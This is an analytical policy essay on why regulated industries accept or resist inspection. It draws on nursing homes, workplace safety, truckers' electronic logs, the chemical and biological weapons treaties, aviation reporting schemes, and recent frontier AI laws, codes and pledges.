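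The director's feeling of having had some control over the process was the only aspect of fairness that predicted improvement. This fits the budget survey's finding that people value a voice because it gives them influence. However, the researchers tested several aspects separately, so one was more likely to stand out by chance. They also asked about fairness after the second inspection, when directors whose homes had just earned better ratings might have remembered the inspectors as better listeners.

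Praise had a clearer effect. Homes improved more when their inspectors said they often gave credit for good work. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of praise was associated with about one and a half more standards met. Praise takes little effort and doesn't change what the law demands, so the cost-based explanation can't easily account for this.

The simplest version of the cost-based explanation did no better. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai asked the directors about detection and punishment. They found partial support for the idea that homes complied more when detection seemed likely, but no support for an effect of how likely or severe punishment seemed, perhaps because directors feared embarrassment more than fines. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, got a similar result for detection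 using both rounds of inspections.

All of these findings come from one group of homes, studied by researchers who had helped develop the theories they were testing. The inspections were also unusually harmonious. Directors agreed with the inspectors on an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings, and almost none appealed. In a more hostile industry, fairness might matter more, or managers might see courtesy as weakness.

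Amirkhanyan's *Managing in the Regulatory Thicket* found that American nursing homes generally provided better care when their managers considered regulation legitimate, except in government-owned homes. In for-profit homes, frequent contact with regulators was associated with lower quality. Regulators probably visit bad homes more often, but the result is still a reason not to assume that more contact will produce more commitment.

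### What inspections achieve by themselves

Safety inspections can reduce workplace injuries on average, whatever managers think of them. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that officials had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that they had not inspected. All were in dangerous industries, and the data covered 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no harm to sales, jobs, credit ratings or company survival.

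The cost of injury claims fell faster than their number, which suggests that companies did not produce the drop in injuries by discouraging workers from claiming. Small injuries are the easiest to hide, and hiding them would make the number of claims fall faster than the cost. The evidence is weaker because the researchers had no list of all the workplaces in the original draw and had to choose the comparison group by matching. The U.S. Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, rates the evidence as moderate for this reason.

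The team later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to choose which of 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 times in 100. The 3% figure would understate the effect of an inspection, because inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of those not chosen. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

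None of these studies measured whether managers thought the inspectors were fair. Inspection therefore seems to work, at least modestly, without any special effort to win companies over. It is harder to say why, since managers may have feared a fine or been glad to repair a dangerous machine that an inspector showed them. The lack of detectable harm to business suggests that inspection can cost companies less than their lobbyists predict.

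Some improvements last only as long as the inspection. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records from nearly every nursing home in the United States. On the busiest day of an inspection, nurses at an average home worked a total of 10.2 more hours than usual, and nursing assistants worked 6.6 more. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients and sent more existing patients to hospital for a short stay. Almost all of these changes ended as soon as the inspectors left. Staffing rose more at for-profit homes and at homes with poor previous ratings, which had more to gain from a better score.

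Safety inspections had lasting effects and nursing-home inspections had brief ones, perhaps because a machine guard stays in place once it is installed, while a nursing home has to keep paying for an extra nurse. Similarly, an AI developer that installs better access controls on its model files for an inspection will probably keep them, but it may not keep as many people testing for dangerous behaviour.

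The nursing-home inspections still identified the better homes, even though all the homes tried to look good for inspectors. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with those who lived closer to a poorly rated one, since distance affects where people go but has little to do with how ill they are. Staying in a highly rated home reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, about 5% of the average.

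Formal citations for bad care also produced some lasting improvements. They had little effect where the standard was vague and the fine was low, as the deterrence model predicts.

### Truck drivers and the electronic log

A rule may fail to achieve its purpose even when monitoring makes people obey it all year round. The United States has limited truckers' hours since the 1930s, because tired drivers cause crashes. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to lie. According to *'Data Driven' Review*, a review of the sociologist Karen Levy's book on trucking, truckers, their employers and their customers had always got around the limits when these cost them money. In 2012 Congress ordered long-distance truckers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving, but the limits stayed the same.

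In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier, narrower version of the mandate because the government had not dealt with the danger that trucking companies would use the devices to harass drivers. Officials then surveyed drivers about harassment, and the final rule of 2015 banned it. But the ban covers only uses of the data that lead a driver to break the hours limits or to drive while ill or exhausted, so it does not stop a company from using the data to nag a well-rested driver about a long lunch.

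The mandate had a narrow safety purpose, but the devices also made it easier for employers to watch drivers for other reasons. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes the mandate as a backbone for corporate monitoring, since companies that had to buy the hardware could add further tracking to it. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy says that drivers found the implied distrust very hard to accept. Many told her that the industry's real problems were low pay, poor conditions and long waits at customers' warehouses.

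The Transportation Department forecast that the federal mandate for truck monitoring devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examined the mandate's effects using data from about four million roadside inspections. Compliance with limits on drivers' hours rose sharply after enforcement began in 2018, but speeding and other unsafe driving also rose, and crashes did not fall. The University of Arkansas article *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* says the mandate may have contributed to an increase in crashes, as drivers hurried to cover more miles in the time they had.

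Many truckers earn money by the mile, so their pay depends on their speed multiplied by their hours. Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile and needs 600 miles a day to make $360. With a paper log, she could drive for 12 hours at 50 miles an hour and write down 11, the legal maximum. An electronic logging device would record the twelfth hour, so she must average about 55 to cover the same distance legally. If a delay at a warehouse leaves her only 10 hours to drive, she must average 60, or stay at 50 and lose $60. The device raised the expected penalty for driving too long but not for driving too fast, and it didn't reduce warehouse delays.

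The changes were concentrated among small carriers and drivers who owned their own trucks. Most of the largest fleets had installed the devices before they had to, so the mandate changed little for them, and Scott and colleagues could use them as a comparison. Small carriers improved most in obeying the hours limits, but their unsafe driving also increased most, and their crashes did not fall relative to the large fleets' crashes.

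Political support followed a similar pattern. The main association of trucking companies backed the mandate, and the association of independent drivers fought it in court. Large fleets had already paid for the devices and would benefit if smaller rivals had to obey the same limits. This fits the cost-based explanation well, although independent drivers also had more reason to feel insulted, because many had never had a boss checking their hours.

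There are several reasons to be cautious about the crash results. Small carriers differ from large ones in their routes, trucks and customers, and booming business in 2018 gave drivers another reason to hurry. Police don't stop trucks at random, and officers may have had more time to look for speeding once they no longer had to decipher paper logs. The mandate might also have prevented some crashes caused by fatigue while speeding caused others. Still, a benefit as large as the official forecast should have been visible, and FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government could not confirm that the mandate had improved safety.

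AI developers are under similar pressure to release models before their competitors. Suppose a regulator requires 30 days of safety testing before every release and installs a tamper-proof clock to check. Marram might test for the full 30 days but start the clock before the model is finished, or assign fewer people to the tests. The clock would still show full compliance, so the regulator would have to examine the tests themselves to find out whether the models were any safer. It might also have to make sure that Marram's rivals could not gain by testing less.

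## Why did some industries agree to inspection of their secrets?

A regulator that examined Marram's safety tests, instead of only timing them, would see information that Marram's rivals would pay for. Chemical companies faced this problem in the 1980s, when governments negotiated a ban on chemical weapons that would send international inspectors into private factories. The companies helped write the inspection rules and then lobbied for the treaty. A decade later, drug companies resisted parts of a similar plan for biological weapons, and the United States rejected that plan in 2001. Airline pilots, who had careers rather than trade secrets at risk, accepted having their flights recorded.

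### Chemical companies at the drafting table

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make medicines, pesticides and fire retardants, so enforcing a ban requires some checks on ordinary factories. The treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to carry them out.

The chemical industry was involved early in efforts to ban chemical weapons. In the late 1970s, workshops run by Pugwash, an international disarmament movement of scientists, included visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden (Trapp, 2012, *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). At a conference in Canberra in 1989, the world's chemical industry declared its full support for a ban.

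The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) is the record of a hearing nine days before the US Senate approved the treaty. Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators that his members had taken part in drafting sessions and put the record-keeping and inspection rules through repeated "live fire tests". Companies could therefore find out what an inspection revealed while there was still time to change the rules. Senator Joe Biden credited them with the thresholds and exemptions that spared most businesses, and gave these estimates of how many American sites the treaty would cover:

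| Chemicals | US sites |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct ingredients with little or no commercial use | 11 |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients with limited commercial use, mostly above 1 ton | fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients with wide commercial use, above 30 tons | about 100 |
| Other organic chemicals, above 200 tons (30 tons for some) | up to 1,800 |

Sites in the last row had to fill in a three-page form giving their location and rough level of production. They would face no routine inspections for three years. After that, there would be at most 20 inspections a year nationwide, so each site would have about a 1 in 90 chance of a visit each year. Breweries, oil refineries and plastics makers were exempt.

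The routine inspections also had a narrow purpose. According to the US export-control agency BIS, inspectors check that a site's declaration is accurate, that its work is commercial, and that it has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the treaty's second review conference, the chemical industry's global umbrella body, ICCA, describes these visits as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations. It wants governments to pursue suspected violations through separate challenge inspections.

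### Managed access

A challenge inspection is much more threatening because one member government can demand an inspection of any site in another, and the host may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. Under a procedure called managed access, the host lets them in without showing them everything. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the treaty's rules for this procedure.

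After a briefing on the site, the inspectors write a plan of what they want to see. The host government can point out sensitive areas unrelated to chemical weapons, and the two sides negotiate access. Staff may put away papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the rest of a recipe stays secret. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and may not keep irrelevant material.

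In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not involve a violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation.

A host can also ask inspectors to choose a fixed number of buildings at random. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five. If one building contains banned work, they have a 25% chance of picking it. If two do, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − (15/20 × 14/19), or about 45%. The host reveals only a quarter of its buildings, but hiding banned work in any building is risky because the host can't know in advance which ones the inspectors will pick.

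Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the senators that managed access would not work. In mock inspections, scientists had taken soil and water from outside rocket-propellant buildings and worked out some of the classified ingredients. At one commercial chemical plant, outdoor samples revealed the product and details of how the company made it. She said a dishonest inspector could secretly collect such samples with a handkerchief or a hollow pen. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that officials would plan each inspection around the company's secrets, but this doesn't address secret sampling.

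Experience has been better than Bailey feared. About a decade later, ICCA reported no major problems with how the OPCW protected confidential business information. But companies might not notice a careful theft, and no government requested a challenge inspection in that first decade. The good record therefore comes from routine visits, which many companies had prepared for by negotiating site-specific rules.

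### What refusal would have cost

The chemical companies may have had no good alternative. According to the CBW Conventions Bulletin (2007), the treaty's trade restrictions were mainly a way to penalise countries that stayed out. Members may not export Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, and Schedule 3 exports to them need a certificate stating their final use. By the time of the Senate hearing, enough countries had ratified the treaty for it to take effect without the United States. If the Senate rejected it, American companies would avoid inspections but lose trade.

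Webber's association had warned that staying out of the treaty could cost $600 million a year in exports. At the hearing he corrected this to $500–600 million in imports and exports combined. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, said more than half of the association's new figure for lost sales came from one pesticide, sold mostly to countries that had also not ratified it. Even the original figure was about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports, a modest loss overall, though it would have fallen heavily on a few companies. Webber thought the true cost would be higher.

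Inspections were also cheap, so a modest loss might have been enough. A company that cares about both money and the ban will support the treaty when

aL + k ≤ T + m

Here a is the chance that an inspection leaks a secret, L is the loss if it does, k is the cost of paperwork and staff time, and T is the cost of staying out. As before, m is willingness, measured here as what the company would pay to support the ban for its own sake.

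For example, a company that joins the treaty might face $100,000 of paperwork and a 1% chance of losing a secret worth $50 million, for an expected cost of $600,000. If staying out would cost it $400,000 in trade, it will support the treaty only if the ban itself is worth at least $200,000 to it. If managed access cuts the chance of a leak to 0.2%, the expected cost of joining falls to $200,000, and the company will support the treaty even if it cares nothing about chemical weapons.

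The history suggests that m was more than zero. Webber said his association had been committed to the treaty for almost 20 years, since long before anyone could have known what staying out would cost. In 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who represented the industry in the negotiations, said publicly that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber told the senators that later drafts had solved this problem, but Carpenter's remark is still hard to explain if companies supported the treaty only because it was harmless. They may have wanted to stop people from associating them with poison gas, which is partly a commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested a cruder one, that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber called this accusation shameful.

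Some companies were uneasy about inspection. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical worried that an inspector could learn his company's methods from the layout and temperatures of its equipment. Helms quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, as saying that big companies cope easily with regulation, which keeps smaller competitors out. Large trucking fleets had a similar advantage under the electronic log mandate. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* lists a second chemical association among the treaty's supporters, and its more than 260 members were typically small businesses.

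Sterling Chemicals' vice-chairman signed the association's endorsement, but the next day Bailey read out a letter of concern from the company's president.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement, that would add inspections. It would have required annual declarations from certain laboratories and factories, allowed visits to declared sites even without an accusation of wrongdoing, and provided for investigations of suspected violations.

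American drug companies accepted part of the proposed inspection system for biological weapons. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) sets out a joint position of the drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, and the Federation of American Scientists. Both accepted declarations, investigations of suspected violations and managed access under rules nearly identical to those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They disagreed over visits without an accusation, which the Federation considered essential and PhRMA considered too risky for companies' secrets and reputations.

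The companies also wanted more control than the chemical rules guaranteed. Site managers, rather than government officials, would decide what inspectors could see. Each company would approve the declaration about its own plant and could comment on proposed inspectors. An investigation would go ahead only if member governments voted for it, whereas under the chemical treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it.

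Drug companies had more to lose from a leak than chemical companies. Klotz and colleagues cite a warning in a congressional bill that losing a single strain of bacteria to an inspector could cost billions of dollars. If a strain is worth $2 billion and the same managed access safeguards leave a 0.2% chance of losing it, the expected loss is $4 million, 40 times the $100,000 for the chemical company above.

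Inspection also put a company's reputation at risk. Bailey described a reciprocal visit in which Russian officials walked out of an American drug plant and told the press, in Russian, that it was involved in making biological weapons. No American outlet picked up the story, but such a rumour could badly damage a company that sells vaccines.

According to Seachrist's report in the trade publication BioWorld, industry representatives also said that the visits would be useless because inspectors would announce them well in advance, giving a weapons maker time to flush its equipment with bleach. The objection was reasonable, but it also suited companies that didn't want visitors. A company worried only about effectiveness might have asked for shorter notice, though that would have caused problems for the people receiving the inspectors.

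The US government agreed that the proposed Biological Weapons Protocol wouldn't work, and in July 2001 its negotiator told the other governments that no amount of redrafting would fix it (Mahley 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the plants that make them are few and recognisable. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved too often for anyone to keep an accurate list.

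The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine chemical inspections a year, and Webber counted about 200 American sites open to them, so a typical site could expect a visit every five years. If the country had 10,000 biological sites, 40 inspections a year would mean one visit per site every 250 years.

Mahley also doubted that managed access could protect drug companies. Even a plant's capacity or equipment layout can reveal a company's plans, so managers would have to hide a great deal. Competitors or hostile governments could then cite whatever was hidden as grounds for suspicion, and the company could clear its name only by revealing its secrets.

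Much of his statement was unrelated to drug companies. The United States ran the largest declared biological defence programme, and he said the protocol put its secrets at risk. Some governments wanted to abolish export controls in return for inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* says hard-line countries in the non-aligned group were no keener on a protocol than the United States seemed to be. Industry's objections may have weakened the plan and supplied some of the arguments against it, but the US government had enough reasons of its own to refuse.

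The drug companies also lost little by refusing. The chemical treaty would have gone ahead without the United States and restricted its trade. The biological talks collapsed after the American announcement, which left no working agreement that could shut American companies out.

It is still unclear whether the inspections could have worked. Chemical companies had settled similar doubts by running trials, and a 1999 US law required the government to test these inspections too. Five years later it had not done so, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report from the Washington research centre CSIS. Fourteen people with long careers in industry, including Carpenter, designed the tests themselves. They proposed five-day inspections in which a team would tour the plant, examine its collection of strains, interview staff and compare records for inconsistencies, while the company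 could black out unrelated secrets. They doubted the common view that the ban could not be verified. They were volunteers and favoured further work on inspections, so they may not have been typical of the industry.

### Pilots and their flight recordings

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

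The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a national reporting scheme the following year. It soon had NASA collect the reports instead, because pilots were more likely to admit mistakes to an organisation that couldn't punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

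A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days also gets some protection if the FAA hears about it from somebody else. The agency can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, mistakes that show the pilot isn't competent, or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

Airlines can detect events that nobody reports, such as an approach that was too fast, by running software on recordings downloaded from their aircraft. Under the usual American agreements, only a "gatekeeper", normally a representative of the pilots' union, can match a recording to a crew. The gatekeeper may call the captain and learn that a controller had asked for the extra speed, and the pilot's manager need not know who was flying. Crowdworkers complained that software ignored this kind of context. A 2001 rule stops the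 FAA from using data from approved programmes for punishment, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Many airlines also have a reporting programme in which a committee of the company, the union and the FAA reviews each report, so pilots have a say in judging individual cases as well as in writing the rules. The committee rejects cases that involve crimes, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

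NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. This shows that people will use a protected system, but not what share of their mistakes they report. Self-interest explains some of the reports. If the FAA has a 10% chance of noticing an altitude error and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in pay, spending half an hour on a report that prevents the suspension is worth $2,000 on average. Reports of errors that nobody else could have noticed are better evidence that people are willing to disclose mistakes, and airlines and unions say the FAA would never have heard about most of the events reported to the company programmes otherwise.

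Those programmes can also break down when trust fails. By the end of 2008, the pilots' programmes at American Airlines, Delta and Comair had lapsed amid disputes between the airlines and the unions, largely over discipline. Too much protection from discipline is also a risk. In 2009 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for unclear guidance that could let employees abuse the programmes to avoid punishment.

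Pilots also stood to lose by refusing, although they faced no trade ban. Without the agreements, they would still have faced the FAA's ordinary penalties and would have lost a source of warnings about dangers that could kill them. Few monitored parties benefit so directly from successful monitoring.

### What so few cases can establish

The two treaties differ in the number of sites, the value of the secrets, the consequences of refusing, the use of trial inspections and the government's interests. With only two cases, any of these differences could explain why the outcomes differed. Aviation adds a third case, but it involves individual employees who have a union. The people who write about all three cases also tend to pick well-known successes and failures.

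Managed access wasn't enough to win agreement, since the biological draft contained almost the same rules and still failed to win it. A penalty for staying out isn't always necessary, because pilots accepted monitoring without one, although they received immunity in exchange.

PhRMA's behaviour is more informative because the same association took different positions on different inspections. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* quotes PhRMA's letter urging the Senate to ratify the chemical treaty, which exempted plants that make organic chemicals by biological processes. PhRMA accepted investigations of suspected biological violations, which would probably be rare, but opposed visits that any declared company could receive. This pattern fits the cost-based explanation well. But PhRMA also found the purpose of those visits least convincing, so the pattern doesn't rule out the fairness explanation.

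Frontier AI shares features with both industries. Its largest data centres are few and conspicuous, like plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons, but a thief could copy the file containing a trained model, much as a thief could grow a stolen strain of bacteria. Researchers are working on technical ways to verify AI work without revealing it. Developers and inspectors could also run trials, as the chemical companies did, to find out how much an inspection would reveal.

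## Why have AI developers welcomed some oversight and fought other oversight?

Frontier AI developers have not yet faced treaty inspections, but since 2024 they have had to decide whether to support a series of laws, codes and pledges. Some would only require them to publish information, while others would let a government block a model's release. The same company has often backed one measure and fought another, as PhRMA did with the two weapons treaties. Companies that sell very similar products have also disagreed about the same bill.

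A company's public position is weaker evidence than an injury record or a roadside inspection, because it is usually part of a negotiation. A company may attack a bill it could accept, hoping for a milder one, or praise a bill it expects to fail.

### Two California bills

Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. If a violation did serious harm or posed an imminent threat, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

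OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up with the others, supported the bill.

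Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one. His objection was about whether the law would serve its purpose. He then convened a panel of experts, who proposed the "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi traces Senate Bill 53 to that proposal and says the bill's purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy.

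Senate Bill 53 does not require audits or require developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators also softened the bill before passing it by cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, excusing false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and keeping companies' summaries of internal risks confidential. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few weeks before it became law, as Ticong reported in *Anthropic Backs SB 53* (2025). Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

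For a developer with a $1 billion model, the maximum fine in the new law is a hundredth of the maximum in the old bill. The new law also fits its stated purpose better and followed a longer consultation. Both explanations of compliance therefore predict that companies would mind the new law less.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. The companies' acceptance of existing laws is therefore hard to interpret. If legislators pass only the bills that companies don't fight hard, the enacted laws will always look acceptable to industry, whatever their merits.

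### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act is compulsory, but it does not specify how developers of general-purpose models should meet many of their duties. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one accepted way to do so. Few AI rules have given developers so much say. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, consulted more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaigners, and released three drafts for comment.

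The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed all three chapters, though Google warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach.

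All of these companies could comment on the same drafts, so the chance to comment can't explain why they reacted differently. Their influence on the drafts might, because a company whose comments changed nothing would have had less reason to think the process fair. Kaplan's complaint that the code went beyond the Act is also about whether the code suited its purpose, but companies know that this sounds better than a complaint about expense. At the time, Meta let anyone download its best models and had little control over what people did with them, so duties to manage risks after release were probably harder for Meta to meet than for a company that kept its models on its own servers.

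xAI's choice is easier to read. The safety chapter dealt with dangers that Musk had warned about for years. The copyright chapter limited how a developer could collect training data, which every developer needs in huge quantities. Musk may sincerely have thought that copyright had no place in a code about dangerous models, but xAI also refused the part that was likely to cost it most.

Refusing the code does not exempt Meta from the Act. Meta has to show its compliance in some other way, and it can expect more questions from the European Commission. Its refusal fits the attitude that Valerie Braithwaite called resistance, because Meta argued openly for a different standard.

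Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to tell whether the code's signatories obey the Act better than Meta does, because the Commission has had these powers for only four months and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

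### One bill, opposite reactions

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate put AI rules into an economic development bill. The rules would require leading developers to have their frontier models independently reviewed at least every 120 days. The evaluators would look for risks of a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people or caused $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

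Illinois already requires an outside audit, but only once a year, and the auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. Massachusetts would add evaluators who judge the model's dangers independently of the developer's guidelines. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection. He compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

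Anthropic called a Massachusetts bill requiring independent model evaluations "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays a report by The Information. In August, OpenAI wrote to the committee handling the bill and to the bill's sponsor, Senator Barry Finegold, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

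OpenAI argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared. But the reviews would follow a fixed schedule, and the state could not stop a release whatever they found, so they could only cause delays indirectly. Engineers who spend weeks preparing a model for evaluators would have less time to finish the next one, and a developer might hold back a product until it could answer an embarrassing public finding.

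Fines are unlikely to be developers' main worry. The rules would cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million and cap fines at $3 million, according to *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The maximum fine would be less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue. Frequent testing by outsiders, with published results, is a much larger burden.

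The proposal may never become law. As Mendelsohn explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026), the state's House passed its version of the economic bill 148 to 2 without any AI rules, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the texts since 30 July. If they don't agree by 5 January, the bill dies. Anthropic has therefore lost nothing so far by supporting the proposal, except some goodwill among its competitors.

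### Pledges after a week of alarm

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over fears that AI could cause human extinction, and former colleagues echoed the warning. That Saturday, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, access badges, and a view of Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editing, including what access they had asked for and not received. Being able to disclose those gaps would make it harder for the company to limit the evaluators quietly.

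Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within hours that they supported the plan. Ough thinks the pledge might last because it could reduce pressure on the companies from legislators. On the cost-based explanation, developers would then be accepting a small burden to avoid a larger one. As an example of how such promises can lapse, Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a safety unit called Superalignment in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

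The day after the pledge, Senator Adam Schiff of California called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and said Congress should make every company accept them, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Once one developer volunteers for a form of oversight, its competitors find it harder to argue that it is impossible.

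*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

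The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the accord remains voluntary.

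OpenAI and Google had agreed to outside audits within weeks of opposing outside evaluations in Massachusetts. In both cases the developer would hire the outsider, but the accord imposed no legal duty, fine or fixed schedule of evaluations. The contrast supports the cost-based explanation, because the same companies responded differently to different burdens. But public alarm had risen sharply in between, and both companies may have been readier to accept any kind of oversight by the end of September.

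### What Congress could demand

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

One of the three, the FRONTIER Act, shows how objections can change a bill. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, objected. In July the two introduced a version that overrode state laws only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules would cover, and the group then backed it, according to Trahan's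 office. Trahan's latest version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Each concession to the campaigners made the bill less useful to a company that wants one set of rules for the whole country. Giving one party a say can make the rules more burdensome for another, so a regulator can't count on consultation to make everyone more willing to accept oversight.

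In October the news site Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill, which the company had been showing to legislators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out its main terms. The table compares the draft with the three bills before Congress.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
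|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the company | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the developer may pay |
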